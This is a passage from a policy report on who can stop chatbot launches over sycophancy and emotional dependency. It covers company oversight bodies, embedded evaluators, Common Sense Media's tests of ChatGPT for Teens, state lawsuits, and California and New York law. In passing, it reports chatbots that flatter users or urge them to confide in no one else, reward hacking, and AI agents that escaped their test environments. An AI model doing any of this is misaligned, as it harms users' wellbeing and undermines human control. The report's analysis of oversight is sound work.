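Minors have a much weaker claim than adults to choose a risky companion for themselves, so a stricter rule for them avoids most of the autonomy objection. The company could allow a single exception, for when the existing version is worse. A separate mode for teenagers is not enough unless it has to meet a standard. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that ChatGPT for Teens failed Common Sense Media's tests in five key areas.

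It is hard to tell which users are minors. OpenAI's age-estimation software sometimes had a 12% error rate in testing, and at that rate a rule that applied only to the teenage mode would miss roughly one minor in eight. To protect those minors, the company would have to hold the default chatbot to the teenage standard too, and offer warmer versions only to adults who prove their age and ask for them.

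## Who can stop a launch

Rules like these protect users only if someone can enforce them against an executive who wants to launch. Suppose that a week before release, a reviewer discovers that a new version of a chatbot encourages lonely teenagers to confide only in it. What happens next depends on whether the reviewer can advise against the launch, delay it, veto it or publish the finding.

A reviewer who can only advise writes a memo, and executives can launch on schedule regardless of what it says. A reviewer who can delay the launch can hold it for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, while engineers check the finding. A reviewer with a veto can keep the new version from the public until satisfied that it should launch. Publishing the memo doesn't directly stop a launch, but it lets parents, journalists and regulators read what the reviewer found.

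A reviewer's powers can be much stronger together than separately. Executives can easily ignore a private memo, but they may hesitate if the reviewer can publish it on launch day. A reviewer who can delay a launch for two weeks and then publish has much of the influence of a veto, but can't keep a useful product from people indefinitely. A report that comes out two months after launch can still help people decide whether to stop using the chatbot, but some of them will already be attached to it.

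### Sign-off and waivers inside companies

OpenAI has disclosed who decides whether its safeguards against catastrophic risks are good enough, but not who approves a model's behaviour towards its users. None of the big developers appears to have disclosed who can waive a failed sycophancy or dependency test, or whether anyone must record the waiver.

A register of approvals and waivers would let directors verify what executives tell them. With one, OpenAI's board could have quickly checked Altman's alleged 2022 assurance about GPT-4.

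A useful entry in such a register would give the model version, the test, the threshold, the score and the reason for launching anyway. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the number of daily users should sign it. The waiver should expire after a month or two, so the company must either fix the fault or argue for the waiver again.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop an OpenAI launch. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI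 Foundation, kept control. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the foundation held about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, and could appoint the company's directors.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, says the most important condition is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. On paper, the committee also has a full veto, because the restructuring agreements let it demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Soon after the deal, the coalition's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

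The committee could presumably veto a launch over dependency, because OpenAI's standard safety tests include emotional reliance. But it would first have to learn of a bad result, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said which scores its staff must report to the committee or how long before a launch.

Critics complain mainly that the people who oversee the company also run it. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company on its promises. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, did not sit on the company board. OpenAI met this condition, which the campaigners call the bare minimum, about six weeks early, in September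 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined Zico Kolter as the second such director.

Their complaint is strongest when stopping a launch would be expensive. A director who sits on both boards has to protect the mission on one and the company's value on the other. The condition on what directors may consider should help, but outsiders can't see why a director voted as they did, and someone who wants to launch can usually argue that the mission will benefit. Since only two directors sit on the foundation's board alone, at least three members of a five-director committee would sit on both boards.

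Overlap between the foundation's board and the company's board has some value, because directors who sit on both hear about products early and understand them better. A separate board might learn of a launch from the news. The obvious compromise is to give directors who are not on the company's board the same information as those who are, and a majority on the committee. CalMatters asked OpenAI what other safeguards might preserve the foundation's independence and received no answer.

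Not For Private Gain has questioned whether a handful of part-time directors is enough for the committee's workload, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI sometimes releases new models only a month apart, and part-time directors can't study every test on every update. But they could read every waiver if company rules required staff to send each one to the committee before launch.

### Other internal bodies

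Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its powers to advise and to call in an outside reviewer concern catastrophic risks, so they would not obviously apply to an update that made Claude more flattering. Google DeepMind's policy doesn't identify the body that accepts a dangerous model's remaining risk.

Internal messages in the New Mexico case suggest that senior safety staff at Meta could object to a product but not block it, and that Zuckerberg's decisions were final. The messages date from early 2024, and Meta may have changed its procedures since.

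OpenAI also has its council of outside experts on wellbeing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the council among the company's "advisory groups", which help guide its work on mental health. The dispute over erotic chats showed that such advice can carry little weight. The members unanimously opposed the feature, but OpenAI still intended to launch it, and the public learned of their objection from the press.

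OpenAI could strengthen the council without giving it a veto. For example, it could let a majority of members delay a feature for a month and publish their reasons. The company would still make the final decision, but only after its customers had a chance to read the objection.

### Five tests of independence

An outside reviewer may still depend on the company in various ways. Five questions help to show how much:

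1. Who selects the reviewer?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the reviewer see?
4. Can the reviewer publish without the company's approval?
5. Can the reviewer hold up a launch?

A company that selects its reviewers can choose lenient ones, and if it pays them, it can decline to hire them again. Even a stubborn reviewer may miss a problem without good access. A reviewer who finds the problem but has no right to publish or delay the launch can only hope that executives will listen.

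### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them access to internal tools, similar to the access its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can make them remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

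A developer's redactions can prevent readers from checking much of the reasoning behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss.

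### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's terms for outside reviewers have become less restrictive. Contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 required reviewers to get its written approval before publishing anything. A year later, the company announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, says that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but can't demand them simply because a finding is unfavourable (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

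Transluce has published the terms of its work with OpenAI. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security problems. These staff may use a handful of models, read the models' written reasoning, and review selected tests and records of earlier test runs. They can ask for more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refuses. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

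Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI was about to release, it couldn't warn the public until the model was out. But it could take the problem to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its full findings unredacted. None of the other agreements comes as close to connecting an outside reviewer with people who can stop a launch.

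Altman promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved for contact approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

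These limits would have mattered for HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, because an assessor who saw only the test scores could easily have missed what staff were discussing on Slack. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of arrangement, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Goodfire's role, by contrast, is closer to a supplier's than to an independent reviewer's, though its work may be valuable. It studies what happens inside a model, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

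### The auditors in the White House accord

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

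An evaluator tests a model or examines whether the company's tests are any good, while an auditor usually checks whether the company followed its own procedures. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran its emotional reliance test, recorded the score and obtained the right signatures, without judging whether the score was acceptable. This would still be useful because no one currently checks whether a waiver exists, but it would do little at a company that has no threshold to waive.

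OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. If the claim is right, a company can satisfy the accord with reviewers who never look at dependency.

### Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute needed no agreement with OpenAI to test ChatGPT's new mode, ChatGPT for Teens. It had run a full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026. After OpenAI announced that mode on 18 August, the institute confirmed that its test accounts were in it and reran the same prompts on the same kinds of account. Comparing the results should show what the new mode changed.

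OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's underlying model that August, so some of the differences in this comparison may come from the model rather than the teenage mode. Either way, testers still found failures afterwards.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, ChatGPT failed to refer users in crisis to help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. The institute sets a pass mark of 95% for five especially severe harms, and ChatGPT fell below it on three. It still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person, despite OpenAI's new instructions against this. It had largely stopped asking follow-up questions that keep people talking, but it still used other language inviting them to stay, even in a crisis.

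Some teenagers may never get the new mode. Testers registered accounts as adults and then told the chatbot they were 13. It acknowledged their age, but OpenAI never switched the accounts to the teenage version during many days of testing. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told parents in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), "At this point, we're recommending that teens don't use it."

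OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. The objection has some merit for parental alerts. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered them, so tests on new accounts may understate how often the parents of established users receive alerts. But a teenager can also open an account in the middle of a crisis. The objection is weaker for the missed referrals, because a teenager who writes about suicide should be referred to help regardless of the account's age.

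The institute takes money from philanthropists and industry, including some of the companies whose products it tests. It says it has full editorial independence, and a rating of "Unacceptable Risk" suggests that the funding did not make it lenient in this case.

### How the arrangements compare

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the accord | Common Sense Media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
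| Who selects the reviewer? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff | The companies | It selects itself |
| Who pays? | Anthropic provides equipment and desks, and says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs | Presumably the companies | Philanthropy and industry |
| What may they see? | Much of what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Selected models, tests and records | Not announced | What any user can see |
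| Can they publish without approval? | Yes, but Anthropic can require redactions | Partly: OpenAI can redact, and Transluce can't report on internal models | Not announced | Yes |
| Can they hold up a launch? | No such power announced | No, but Transluce can go to a committee that can | No such power announced | No |
| Are dependency or sycophancy in scope? | Neither named | Neither named, though Transluce covers manipulation | Neither named | Dependency, for under-18s |

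The only reviewer that tests for dependency has the least access and can start only after launch. The reviewers inside the companies mainly check whether models might escape human control. That focus is understandable after the Hugging Face breach, but it means the new arrangements give ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude little protection against flattery or isolation.

Transluce's review comes closest to covering emotional reliance. It covers deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring to earn a high mark without doing the task properly. A sycophantic model does something similar when it wins approval with flattery. Transluce has also simulated users in mental health crises. It plans a fuller assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, and the two could still add emotional reliance because they have not settled the details.

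### Objections to outside review

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public. Anthropic points out that information about its safety work could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should still publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. That would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator.

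Dependency tests need less secrecy than most safety tests. A transcript of a chatbot begging a lonely user to stay won't help anyone build a weapon, and it reveals little about how to train a model. A reviewer still has to keep real users' conversations private and hide the test prompts so that engineers can't train on them. But the reviewer can publish the failure rate and a few simulated conversations, then drop those conversations from the test.

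Outside review could also delay launches. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publishing them. This is sensible for a security flaw, because attackers could exploit it as soon as they read about it. But a clingy chatbot can harm people whether or not the problem is published, and a delay in publishing leaves them using it without a warning. Companies should therefore get the time for repairs before the launch.

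A thorough review can be too slow to decide whether a model launches, and it can't decide that if it depends on evidence from after the launch. In May, METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but more evidence had emerged since the model's release.

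For dependency, reviewers could save time by approving the test and its threshold in advance. Software would then run the test on each new version, and the reviewers would step in only if a version failed or the company wanted a waiver. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If two of five updates failed and reviewers could hold each for up to two weeks, the reviews would delay the company's launches by at most four weeks a year. The company might need longer to fix the faults, but the reviews wouldn't be the cause of that delay.

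There may also be too few qualified reviewers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic properly, and METR has since agreed to work at OpenAI as well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Cotra acknowledges that evaluators lack the capacity to be fully transparent. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that reviewers need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

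The shortage of qualified reviewers is probably less severe for dependency tests. Review teams would need clinicians, statisticians and people who study adolescents, who are easier to find than people who can inspect how a company trains its models. Some clinicians have advised OpenAI, which makes them less independent judges of its products. Clinicians also often disagree about what makes a good reply, so they would need narrow written criteria to produce comparable results.

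The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers may become too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A month before METR's staff moved into Anthropic, Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standards for accountants. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

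In the May review, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. This is evidence that METR doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, so the criticism did the company little harm. Disagreement a week before an expensive launch would be a harder test of what Anthropic will tolerate. Gyges is right that Anthropic could then end the arrangement, though it would have to explain why to a public that knew METR had been there.

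OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon people can move between a reviewer and the company it reviews. OpenAI also says that it never makes payment depend on the results of an assessment. This protects a reviewer's current fee, but a harsh report could still lose it future work. Suppose a reviewer earns 60% of its income from one developer. If it publishes a harsh report and loses the contract, it may have to dismiss more than half its staff. A safer system would have all developers pay into a common fund, which an outside body would use to assign reviewers.

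Reviewers need influence over launch decisions as well as independence from the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. Even with a well-funded reviewer who had complete access, a company could still launch a chatbot that had failed every dependency test. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The state attorneys general who want outside audits of chatbots will also have to decide who chooses the auditor and what a company must do when the auditor finds a problem.

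## What the law requires and what regulators propose

Suppose that in 12 of 100 test conversations, a company's new chatbot urges lonely users to confide in no one else, up from four with the old version. Lawmakers could impose four duties on the company. A duty to test would require it to run those conversations. A duty to disclose would require it to tell users, a regulator or the public about the 12 failures. A duty to act on the result would require it to respond to the failures, for example by retraining the model or warning users. A duty not to launch would require it to keep the new version from the public until that version passed.

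A company can be required to test its product, publish the results, or act on them without being required to do all three. If it has to publish any test results but doesn't have to run tests, it can comply by running none. A company that has to test but doesn't have to act on the results can still launch on schedule after a bad result.

### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies asking for something close to all four. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's list, 38 of them represented states and the rest represented Washington DC and three US territories. The attorney general of California, where most of the companies are based, did not sign.

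Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2025) has posted online, contains 16 demands. They want the companies to run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" for sycophantic and delusional outputs before offering a model to the public, and to publicly commit to releasing the results before each rollout. They also want the companies to keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where people type, notify users who may have seen a harmful output, and recall a chatbot if they can't stem its dangerous outputs.

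The attorneys general also demanded that each company name the executives responsible for sycophancy and for product releases, judge staff partly on safety outcomes, and "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". They did not explain how to achieve that separation. At a start-up, the same founder may be responsible for both revenue and safety.

The attorneys general also asked for independent audits of the models, which state and federal regulators could review. They asked that academics and civil society groups be free to evaluate systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval, but they did not request the same freedom to publish for auditors.

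The letter is vaguest about what should happen when a model fails. It says companies should test "to ensure the models do not produce" harmful outputs. Taken literally, no chatbot could meet that standard, because a model that writes billions of replies will flatter someone into a bad decision. The word "reasonable" leaves room for a threshold, but the attorneys general didn't propose one or say who should set it. A recall doesn't settle whether a product should launch, because it happens afterward.

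The attorneys general's definitions would also make a poor basis for a test. They define a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", which would include the wrong date for a battle. Their definition of sycophancy is more useful because it lists behaviour that a grader could look for, such as fuelling anger or urging impulsive actions. OpenAI used almost the same words in a May 2025 post to describe what went wrong with HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o. The attorneys general cite that post about this one model as evidence that developers in general know sycophancy can endanger users.

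Because a letter can't create a legal duty, the attorneys general relied on duties they said companies already had: to warn users of risks, to protect children's privacy, not to market defective products, and not to deceive people or treat them unfairly. They also cited state laws on children's products. Vermont imposes a duty of care towards children. Maryland requires companies to assess the impact of such products, which is the closest thing in the letter to an existing duty to test.

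### Investigations after the deadline

The companies had until 16 January 2026 to confirm that they would make the changes. The attorneys general set no penalty for missing the deadline, but they could still sue under existing law. In early 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes this as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June.

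Less than two weeks later, a group of states served OpenAI with a subpoena. Its subjects include user engagement and retention, activities related to minors and older people, company policies and "model sycophancy", according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) puts the group at 42, the same number that signed the letter, while the Associated Press report in PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) mentions only "several states". OpenAI said it would respond constructively.

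A company that receives a subpoena must hand over the documents or persuade a court to narrow the request, though a subpoena is not an accusation. This subpoena could give investigators information the public lacks, such as sycophancy scores for versions that OpenAI never released, or a record of who approved a launch after a bad test result.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harmful effects of companion chatbots before and after release. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which doesn't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC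 issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The newer investigation reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, but it is unclear whether it also covers dependency.

On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI. Five of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the letter, and Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska had not. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states have the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. The suits are best read as one argument filed in eight courts rather than as the results of eight independent investigations.

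### How a test result becomes evidence

The plaintiffs in all these suits rely on older rules, not on a law about testing chatbots. Under those rules, a company's own test results can help plaintiffs in several ways. Suppose the company whose new chatbot failed 12 of 100 conversations launched it anyway and advertised it as its safest product yet.

In a negligence claim, a plaintiff has to prove that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused them harm. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known formula for reasonable care in 1947. A defendant is careless if

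cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose two more weeks of training would have cost the company $2 million, and the new version could be expected to harm 100 more users than the old one, at an average loss of $50,000 each. The expected harm is $5 million, more than the extra training would have cost, so a jury could find the company careless. Without the test, the company could argue that nobody had reason to expect those injuries. But a test of the model's replies gives only a rough idea of how likely harm is.

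Product liability law focuses more on the product than on its maker's conduct. In many states, a plaintiff who claims that a design is defective must show that a safer one was feasible. This can be much easier when a new version is less safe than the old one, because the company has already built and sold the safer design. A company whose chatbot goes from four failures to 12 is therefore more exposed to such a claim than one whose chatbot has always failed 12 times. The company could respond that the old version was worse in other ways, as OpenAI could about the predecessor of GPT-5.1 Thinking.

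A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The test result helps show that the company knew of a risk its customers didn't. A general notice that chatbots make mistakes may not be enough, because a parent who read it wouldn't learn that this chatbot discourages teenagers from confiding in anyone else.

In a consumer protection case, lawyers compare the company's advertising with its internal test results. A state usually doesn't have to prove that the chatbot injured a particular person, only that the company's statements were likely to mislead. This kind of claim therefore suits dependency cases, where it is hard to show what caused one person's isolation.

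OpenAI published GPT-5.1's emotional reliance scores in its system card, so a plaintiff could easily prove that the company knew about the regression but would struggle to show that it hid the problem. The state might reply that parents see advertisements, not system cards. OpenAI had no sycophancy score for HH, however, so a lawyer would have to use testers' impressions and Slack messages to prove what the company knew.

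Courts have a partial answer to the worry that companies will stop looking for problems. To avoid discouraging repairs, most American courts don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective. California's courts allow such evidence in strict product liability cases, and many of the private suits against OpenAI are in California. Where the rule does apply, it excludes evidence of the repair but not necessarily the test result that prompted it.

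### The claims against OpenAI

Florida combines all of these theories in its suit against OpenAI. It accuses the company of violating product liability laws, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). It also says OpenAI failed to warn about risks including "behavioral addiction", as State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* notes. Florida wants the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

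Much of Florida's complaint contrasts OpenAI's public statements with internal ones. OpenAI's LinkedIn advertisements told parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections" built in, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that the state also quotes an email to the board from Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of advanced AI. Leike wrote that OpenAI was putting "the product and revenue above all else", with alignment and safety third.

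The email is damaging and supports the claim that a senior researcher thought OpenAI's priorities were wrong. But it doesn't show that anyone had measured whether GPT-4o made users dependent, and Leike's team was concerned with other risks. A jury might still use the email to interpret later decisions, such as the launch of HH.

The eight states say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). On this theory, a company that tells the public it tests its products has made a promise about their quality, and can break consumer law if the tests are not thorough enough to support that promise. A court that accepted this would have to decide how much testing is adequate. It might look to the company's own policies, to what competitors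 do, or to experts who disagree with one another.

The states differ in emphasis. Arizona says ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities. Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors. Nebraska relies on two general consumer laws and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

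The Associated Press points out that all the incidents in these complaints may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The timing wouldn't excuse earlier deception, but it matters for any order about the current product. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is less dangerous, and the failures Common Sense Media found in October lend some support to that claim.

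Private plaintiffs have a harder task, because each must show what the chatbot did to them. In a complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025), Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin seeks damages from OpenAI and Altman and an order requiring the company to add safeguards. He calls his injuries "avoidable, design-based harms". The attorneys general's letter cites a Wall Street Journal article about his case as an example of someone hospitalised for psychosis.

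A poor average score on OpenAI's tests would be useful background in Irwin's case, but his own conversations matter more. His lawyers could ask an expert to run OpenAI's detection tools on them, as Steven Adler did with Allan Brooks's conversations. Many flags would suggest that the company had the means to notice the problem, but they wouldn't prove that Irwin would have stayed well if ChatGPT had answered differently.

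Irwin's case is one of many. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California when it filed four more on the day the eight states sued. A California court is handling many of them together, which may let lawyers for several families use the same internal documents.

### OpenAI's defences and the first rulings

OpenAI gave its most detailed defence in November 2025, in response to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents. It argued that his death resulted from misuse of ChatGPT, whose terms forbid minors from using it without a parent's consent, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

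The number of referrals is relevant, but a chatbot can give someone a crisis line's number in one message and talk them out of calling it in the next. The misuse argument is also weaker if the company expected the misuse, since manufacturers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI would struggle to claim it never expected such behaviour if it had tested the model with simulated users who pushed for bad replies.

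Free speech is another possible defence. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a state might find it hard to punish a company for flattery, which is usually legal from a person. The state would have a stronger case against misleading claims in the company's own advertising, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

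The best-known ruling on this question so far came in May 2025, in a suit against another company, Character Technologies, by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself. A federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and let claims about the product's design go ahead. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision and no jury weighed the evidence.

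In September 2026, another federal judge sent Florida's case against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling decided only which court would hear the case. Because Florida and the eight other states are each suing in their own courts, judges may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

OpenAI told reporters that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and was ready to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The call for industry-wide policies is a fair point about making policy through lawsuits, because a judgment against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, but it doesn't answer the allegation that the company misled people.

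### What a court could order

Courts award damages after harm has occurred, but a judge can also order a company to change or withhold a product. On 28 September 2026, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

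The request about prolonged conversations directly addresses dependency, and a judge could check compliance by having someone test the product. The request about guardrails is much vaguer. An order would have to specify who judges the guardrails and what counts as enough. OpenAI left the same questions open when it promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. Florida argues that OpenAI's leaders have in effect asked for such restraint themselves: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

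Arkansas has similarly asked the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The state is worried about AI agents that escaped from their test environments. An order in those words could also delay tests for sycophancy and dependency, which carry no such danger, so a judge would need to define the prohibited tests narrowly. Arkansas is also seeking fines of $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person.

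A settlement may be more likely than a court order to produce detailed rules. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, ending claims by nearly every state. An agreement with OpenAI could specify a test, a threshold and an outside monitor, none of which a jury verdict would provide. It would bind only OpenAI, and only while it was in force.

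### California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT can keep someone company, though OpenAI could argue that this isn't its purpose.

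Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have and publish a protocol for preventing replies that encourage suicide or self-harm. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

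The law therefore requires action on suicide but doesn't require anyone to test whether a chatbot makes its users dependent. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular outside audits and restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed both provisions. The only remaining measure on dependency is the reminder to take a break, which a teenager can easily dismiss.

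New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and is similar but shorter. An operator must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. It must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours afterward, that they are not talking to a human. These reminders address deception more than attachment, since many people who love a chatbot already know what it is.

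California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address testing more fully, but they concern catastrophes. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Dependency harms people one at a time, so it falls outside this definition however many people it affects.

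The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition, which would not have covered dependency anyway. Its removal shows how reluctant legislators are to ban a launch, even when a model could cause mass deaths.

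### The European Union and China

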